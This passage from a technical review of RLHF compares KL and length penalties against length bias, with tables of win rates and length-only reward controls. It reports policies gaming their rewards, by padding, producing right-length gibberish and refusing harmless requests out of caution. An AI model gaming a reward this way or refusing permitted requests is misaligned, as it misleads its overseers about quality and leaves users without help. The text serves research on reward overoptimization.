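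This comparison uses only a single pair of runs, though, and the policy failed to train at all with the length penalty on WebGPT and Stack. The higher β produced a usable policy in all three settings, so it may be the safer choice for a developer who can do only one run, even though it is less effective where the penalty works.

Park and colleagues compared the two approaches more broadly using DPO, which has the same β in its objective. They trained models on dialogue and summaries with β between 0.05 and 0.5, and lower values gave longer answers. They then added the length penalty to low-β runs until the answers were about as long as those from β = 0.5, and had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. The penalized low-β models had significantly higher win rates than the β = 0.5 models, by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries.

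The penalized models had also moved further from the SFT model in KL, and KL and length were only weakly correlated across all the runs. Much of what a policy learns evidently has little to do with length, and a high β suppresses that learning too. This is the clearest evidence for controlling length with α instead of β, but it comes from DPO, where a length penalty cannot make optimization fail as it did for PPO on WebGPT and Stack.

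### Sweeps of β

*ODIN* varied β in PPO with a learned reward model, using values of 0.0025, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02, although some runs at the lowest value were unfinished. A larger β kept responses from growing too long, but the policy stayed closer to the SFT model and its win score fell. The paper suggests that smaller values could give better results. Raising β therefore seems to have limited length while lowering the score, whereas the linear length penalty improved the score at a given length.

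The trade-off became much weaker when the program also clipped the reward model's scores. Clipping limits the reward for length, so it partly replaces a high β. β also made little difference for policies whose answers were about as long as the SFT model's.

*ODIN*'s first ReMax runs mostly produced answers averaging more than 225 tokens, so the paper added runs with β between 0.005 and 0.0095 to obtain policies across a wider range of lengths. This is a reasonable way to fill in a score-length frontier, but it doesn't mean that a fixed change in β will shorten answers by a predictable amount in other setups.

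Two other studies also suggest that a KL penalty keeps responses shorter. Dai and colleagues found, in experiments with a gold reward model, that plain PPO approached the maximum generation length, while PPO with a KL penalty gave shorter responses. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) trained translation models with GRPO and rewards based on translation quality. With no KL penalty (β = 0), responses first became shorter, then fluctuated and tended to grow. Most of the improvement in translation came before the substantial growth in length, so the extra reasoning text was not the main source of quality in that setting.

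A developer can't choose β for length alone, because β also has to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, found the best human ratings with β at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor results at 0 and 2. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024), which tested PPO on a small puzzle task, found no satisfactory KL setting with a learned reward model, because a strong penalty impeded learning and a weak one let performance drop.

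The effect of a low β also depends on the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* found that overall performance fell sharply at low β with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, but much less with a 70-billion-parameter one. AlpacaEval 2 scores were highest at the lowest β shown, even as scores on grade-school mathematics dropped. The reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences and GPT-4 was also the judge, so a developer who relies on chat win rate alone could set β too low.

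### Both remedies against a common opponent

The largest set of PPO runs covering both KL penalties and length penalties is in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Its own method, EPPO, penalizes changes in energy loss, a quantity measured in the model's final layer. The paper compares EPPO with PPO plus a KL penalty and with PPO plus the linear length penalty of Singhal and colleagues, using learned reward models and four language models of seven or eight billion parameters.

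GPT-4 compared each remedy's answers with EPPO's, but did not compare the remedies with each other. The table gives EPPO's win percentage minus its loss percentage, so a smaller number means the remedy did better against EPPO. The first number in each cell is for the KL penalty and the second is for the length penalty.

| KL penalty / length charge | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue | AlpacaFarm | Summaries |
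|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 48 / 60 | 25 / 34 | 31 / 42 | 39 / 24 |
| Llama2-7B | 27 / 34 | 35 / 14 | 15 / 29 | 38 / 32 |
| Mistral-7B | 12 / 22 | 2 / 21 | 20 / 26 | 28 / 24 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 47 / 56 | 23 / 36 | 30 / 37 | 36 / 30 |

The KL penalty beat the length penalty in 11 of the 12 dialogue comparisons, but the length penalty did better on summaries with all four models. Both beat plain PPO everywhere. Human evaluators saw the same pattern with Llama3-8B. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, EPPO's margin was 30 points over the KL penalty and 37 over the length penalty. On summaries, the margins were 31 and 20 points.

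A likely reason is that the reward models had different faults in the two tasks. Miao and colleagues found that bad dialogue answers were often padded, but sometimes refused harmless requests out of caution, which a length penalty does not directly address. Bad summaries mostly included unnecessary detail or repeated the original text, and a length penalty discourages both. On AlpacaFarm, plain PPO's win rate fell sharply late in training. The length penalty reduced this decline, while the KL penalty largely prevented it but also limited the improvement.

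However, Miao and colleagues tuned the KL coefficient more thoroughly than the length penalty. They chose β from five values between 0.0001 and 0.5 but used a single length setting for each task, N = 250 for dialogue and N = 100 for summaries. Relative to the spread of rewards, the penalty per token was therefore 2.5 times as large for summaries as for dialogue, which may have contributed to the length penalty's success on summaries.

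| EPPO's margin over PPO with a KL penalty, Llama3-8B | AlpacaFarm | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.0001 | 49 | 51 |
| β = 0.001 | 39 | 48 |
| β = 0.01 | 31 | 45 |
| β = 0.1 | 40 | 39 |
| β = 0.5 | 43 | 49 |

The best β was 0.01 for dialogue but 0.1 for summaries. The length penalty's margin on AlpacaFarm was 42, so most of the KL penalty's advantage there depended on choosing β well. On summaries, the length penalty's margin of 24 was larger than the margin for any β in the sweep. These comparisons do not match answers by length, so they do not show which penalty gives better answers at a given number of tokens.

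### Choosing one or using both

Raising β is the better first remedy when the policy exploits the reward model in several ways, such as padding, refusals and strange phrasing. A length penalty is better when answers are good but too long, because it leaves the policy free to change in other respects. If almost all of the reward gain comes from length, as on WebGPT, neither remedy can supply the missing signal about quality, and the reward model needs to be improved.

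A length penalty and a KL term can be used together, as they were in *ODIN*'s runs. Their combined effect at the optimum follows from the ratio derived earlier. The next table shows the factor by which 100 extra tokens multiply an answer's weight, assuming each token adds 0.006 to the reward.

| | β = 0.04 | β = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 3.3 million | 148 |
| α = 0.004 | 148 | 5.3 |
| α = 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.19 |

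Raising β moves every factor closer to 1. This shortens answers when α is below break-even, so the two remedies reinforce each other. When α is above break-even, the policy is already moving toward shorter answers than the SFT model's, and a higher β makes them longer again. Answers can therefore grow when a developer raises both coefficients, even if the code is correct.

A KL term can therefore reduce the harm from an excessive length penalty. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) found that a language model fine-tuned under a length penalty saved tokens by choosing shorter grammatical constructions, even where these made its language less like people's. The model did the same with constructions that had not appeared in training. A KL term should discourage this drift, since it penalizes the model for favoring wording that the SFT model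 rarely used.

It makes sense to choose β first, from a range that keeps the reward model's scores in line with human judgments, and then sweep α. If β changes later, the break-even coefficient stays the same for a given slope, but the best α may change, so it is worth retesting a few values on either side of the old one.

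## Comparison with runs that reward only length

Standard PPO beat the SFT model in most comparisons, even though much of its reward gain came from longer answers. To see how much the learned reward contributed, Singhal and colleagues ran a control in which the reward depended only on the number of tokens. If PPO with that reward wins about as often as PPO with a reward model, the reward model has added little that the test can detect, either because it learned little beyond length or because the judges can't see what else it learned.

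### A reward with a target length

The length-only reward is

R*(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|

where L is a target length: 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues chose targets that let answers grow without becoming too long. On RLCD, an answer of 59 tokens (the SFT average) earns 0.49, one of 120 earns 1, and one of 180 earns 0.5. Beyond the target, the formula works like a linear charge of 1/L per token.

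They compared each policy's answers with the SFT model's on 500 held-out prompts per setting, using 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models.

| Win rate against the SFT model (average tokens) | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only PPO | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only PPO without the KL term | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
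| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Length-only PPO's win rate came within two points of standard PPO's in every setting. With 500 prompts, the standard error of each win rate is about two points, so the learned reward could be several points better or worse than the length-only reward without the test detecting it. The test also compared each policy only with the SFT model, not with the other policy.

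The most striking result is on WebGPT, where standard PPO's win rate was only two points higher than the length-only policy's, even though its answers were almost twice as long and the judges tend to favor length.

The length-only reward on WebGPT rises by 0.0064 per token up to the target, close to the earlier estimate of 0.006 for the learned reward. Yet answers grew by 18 tokens with the length-only reward, compared with 130 with the learned reward. The learned reward may have risen more steeply for short answers than the 0.006 average suggests.

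### Why length alone does not explain the wins

Singhal and colleagues tested whether judges with a length bias would favor any longer answer by sampling eight answers per prompt from the SFT model and keeping the longest. On WebGPT, these answers were 23 tokens longer than the length-only policy's but scored eight points lower. On RLCD, they were 19 tokens longer and scored 12 points lower. Length-only training evidently changed something besides length, at least in those two settings. On Stack, both sets of answers were close to the token limit and scored about the same.

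This is surprising because two answers of the same length have the same R*, so at the optimum their relative probabilities are the same as in the SFT model. A fully optimized length-only policy would produce the SFT model's answers, but with those near the target length appearing more often.

Two explanations are plausible. First, picking the longest of eight answers may favor ones that rambled, while a target favors moderately long ones, and average lengths don't show this difference. Second, PPO changes weights that affect every answer, so training for length could shift the policy toward a more explanatory style before it reaches the optimum. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

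Removing the KL term lowered the win rate to 51% on RLCD and 53% on WebGPT, neither significantly above 50%. Without that term, any answer of exactly L tokens is optimal, even one that repeats a single word. Singhal and colleagues suggest that repetitive or otherwise degenerate answers would have a high KL divergence from the SFT model, so the KL penalty may force the policy to reach the target length by writing more descriptively.

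That explanation is reasonable but untested, and the Stack run lost only one point without the KL term. The RLCD run also missed its target. A 163-token answer earns 0.64, less than the 0.82 for a 98-token answer. Training cut RLCD answers off at 156 tokens while the evaluation allowed 256, so the policy may never have learned when to stop, which could partly explain its poor win rate.

Fan, Hu and Zhou (2023), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Actual Combat*, used output length as a test task for PPO over a longer run. A program can compute this reward exactly, which rules out reward model errors. A Chinese-language version of Llama-7B received a reward of 1 if its output was close enough to a target length and 0 otherwise. They counted an output as valid if its length was within 50% of the target and it had no corrupted characters.

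| Valid outputs | Before PPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Target of 100 tokens | 70% | 100% |
| Target of 20 tokens | 36% | 88% |
| Target of 10 tokens | 49% | 70% |

PPO clearly learned the 100-token target, raising the average length from 36.75 tokens to 101.75, although the starting figures are hard to reconcile. The 70% of outputs with at least 50 tokens would alone contribute at least 35 tokens to the starting average.

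With more training, the policy wrote gibberish of the right length. When Fan and colleagues penalized that gibberish, the policy produced other nonsense. They also tried adding the output's length after gzip compression to the reward, since repetitive text compresses well, but this made no visible difference. They did not measure answer quality, so their study does not show whether length-only PPO can match a learned reward, but it does show that the good win rates of a short length-only run may not last.

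### Penalized runs and length-only runs

Singhal and colleagues did not compare penalized PPO directly with length-only PPO, but an indirect comparison is possible on RLCD, the only setting where their length penalty worked. The penalized policy won 44% of comparisons with standard PPO, which did about as well against the SFT model as the length-only policy did. This suggests that the penalized policy would lose to the length-only one.

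The Bradley-Terry formula turns the chain into a number if one score per policy can describe all the verdicts. The log odds then add up:

ln(0.44/0.56) + ln(0.63/0.37) − ln(0.64/0.36) = −0.241 + 0.532 − 0.575 = −0.284

These odds correspond to a win rate of 43% for the penalized policy, with a 95% interval of roughly 36% to 51% because the estimate combines the sampling errors of three comparisons. The interval does not account for differences between training runs, and each method has only one run here.

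The assumption of a single score is also doubtful. Judges may prefer one policy for its detail and another for its accuracy, in which case wins over a shared opponent don't predict which policy would win a direct comparison. The penalized answers also averaged 72 tokens, compared with 98 for the length-only policy, so a judge that favors longer answers could put the penalized policy seven points behind even if the two were equally good.

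The answer lengths are closer on WebGPT, although the restraints are different. PPO with reward scaling and PPO that omitted long answers won 49% and 48% against standard PPO, with answers of about 128 tokens. By the same calculation, the length-only policy would win 48% with answers of 118 tokens. The learned reward again shows no visible advantage over a token count, though this estimate also depends on a shared opponent.

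A direct test would need one more PPO run for each penalized policy. A developer could adjust L until the length-only policy's average length matched the penalized policy's, then have people compare the two policies' outputs. If they didn't prefer the penalized policy's outputs, the learned reward would have added little that they valued at that length.

### Stronger reward models and longer training

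The control used weak reward models and 7B policies trained with small LoRA adapters. Singhal and colleagues also trained reward models on Llama 2 13B and found only marginal gains in accuracy, so a modestly larger reward model would probably not have changed the result. They did not repeat PPO with the larger models.

Changing the preference data had a larger effect. On Stack, PPO with a reward model trained on length-balanced pairs beat standard PPO in 57% of comparisons, with answers of 148 tokens instead of 257. The length-only policy would score about 51% against standard PPO by the shared-opponent calculation. A learned reward can therefore add something besides length that these judges detect, even when its answers are much shorter. On RLCD, however, the same change gave a win rate of only 44%.

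Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, came closest to repeating the control. Like Singhal and colleagues, they trained 7B models with PPO and LoRA, but for up to 5,000 steps rather than at most 400. Their length-only reward was the number of words divided by 100, with no target length. Every 500 steps, they scored the policy with StarlingRM-34B, a much stronger reward model they used as a proxy for human judgment. The StarlingRM-34B score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps, then kept falling while the length reward continued to rise.

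The next table compares the selected policies from two sets of runs, one using prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data and the other from AlpacaFarm. GPT-4 judged their AlpacaEval answers against those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The last column shows overlap with reference answers on a range of language tasks, many of which need short or tightly constrained outputs.

| Reward used in PPO | Anthropic win rate | Anthropic tokens | AlpacaFarm win rate | AlpacaFarm task score |
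|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 15.9% | 126 | 23.2% | 34.9 |
| Length only | 16.9% | 351 | 24.1% | 7.4 |
| Length × share of unique three-word sequences | 20.3% | 285 | 41.6% | 13.1 |
| UltraRM-13B | 28.0% | 213 | 34.1% | 28.8 |
| StarlingRM-34B | 29.1% | 220 | 44.0% | 17.3 |

Rewarding only length barely improved the win rate, while both learned rewards improved it by more than 10 points. These policies were also 7B models with LoRA adapters, so a learned reward can beat a length-only reward even when the policy is small and trained with adapters. Kim and Seo suggest that the runs by Singhal and colleagues were too short to show the decline.

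Their comparison is harsher on the length-only reward in two ways, though. The reward had no target length, so the policy always gained by writing more. They also selected checkpoints by training reward, which in this run favored long answers even after StarlingRM's score had begun to fall, so an earlier checkpoint might have done better.

The third row complicates the case for learned rewards. Multiplying length by the share of unique three-word sequences, a reward that does not depend on the prompt, raised the AlpacaFarm win rate to 41.6%, above PPO with UltraRM-13B and close to PPO with StarlingRM-34B. Repetition evidently caused much of the failure of length alone. Singhal and colleagues discouraged it with a KL term during training and a repetition penalty when they sampled answers for evaluation. But the same policy's score on the language tasks fell from 34.9 to 13.1, a serious loss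 that the win rate did not reflect, and PPO with StarlingRM-34B lost almost as much.

On Vicuna-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers judged by GPT-4, the length-only policy from the Anthropic runs scored 67.5% against the SFT model. PPO scored 59.4% and 61.3% with two weaker reward models, and 73.8% and 79.4% with the two strong ones. With so few questions, the smaller gaps could be noise, but the order suggests that the length-only baseline is harder to beat with a weak reward model than with a strong one.

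### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Searches of recent preprints found no 2025 or 2026 rerun of the length-only control with a preference reward model. Several newer experiments are relevant to the same question, but they use GRPO or related algorithms, and none isolates length in the same way.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) used a reward based on eight features of an answer, including its length. A small classifier learned to distinguish expert demonstrations from the policy's answers, and GRPO trained Qwen2.5-3B to make its answers more like the experts'. With the classifier held fixed, answers grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and the policy won 58.1% of decided comparisons with the original chat model, down from 79.0% for the SFT model it started from. When length was removed from the features, the policy trained with a fixed classifier won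 83.7%.

The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which favored padded answers in Soumik's test, so a bias toward length would have helped the longer answers, but their win rate still fell. Although the reward was not based only on length, and the answers grew to nearly three times the length of the demonstrations, far longer than the targets of Singhal and colleagues encouraged, the result shows that pursuing length can now lower a win rate, even with a judge that tends to favor it.

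*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) compared several rewards in GRPO training, including one from a reward model whose scores correlated strongly with length. By step 60, the model trained on that reward was producing the maximum of 1,024 tokens. Human preferences largely agreed with the AI judge's ranking of the trained models, except that people rated this one lower because its answers were too wordy. Human raters might therefore prefer a policy trained on a learned reward to one trained only on length, even if AI judges rate the two equally.

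Other recent runs improved without making answers longer, so token count cannot easily explain their gains. GR³, the multiplicative method of Li and colleagues, raised Qwen3-8B's Arena-Hard score by 15.6 points with almost no change in average length. Weng and colleagues went further with a method that gives shorter answers a bonus only if the learned reward already favors them. They trained Qwen3-4B with GSPO, and GPT-4.1 judged the benchmarks that needed a judge.

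| Qwen3-4B | Average score | Average tokens | Creative writing | Hard prompts | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.5 | 3,792 | 16.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 |
| Learned reward alone | 32.0 | 4,207 | 48.2 | 21.0 | 26.9 |
| Learned reward with the bonus | 32.3 | 2,845 | 50.5 | 20.4 | 26.0 |

The policy trained with the bonus used 25% fewer tokens than the original model and kept the whole gain in average score. However, the token counts include reasoning, so the final answers may have grown while the reasoning shrank. Most of the gain came from creative writing, and instruction following became slightly worse. The result is good evidence that training on the learned reward changed more than total length, but it doesn't show a broad improvement.

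The control can also be run on mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answers, so no judge is needed. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained six models with GRPO, rewarding answers for having the right format and being close to half the maximum length, but not for being correct. The models' average scores on three benchmarks were 92% to 107% of those reached when correct answers were rewarded.

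Those percentages include what the models could do before training. As a share of the improvement from the correctness reward, the range is wider, from 78% to 123%. Much of the improvement came from rewarding format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 36.6 to 51.6 when Xin and colleagues rewarded format alone. It reached 56.8 when they also rewarded length, and 53.0 with the correctness reward. One of the benchmarks has only 30 problems, so small differences mean little.

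The target also mattered in Xin and colleagues' experiments. When they combined a correctness reward with one that simply rose with length, 52.9% of answers reached the token limit by step 54 and accuracy fell sharply.
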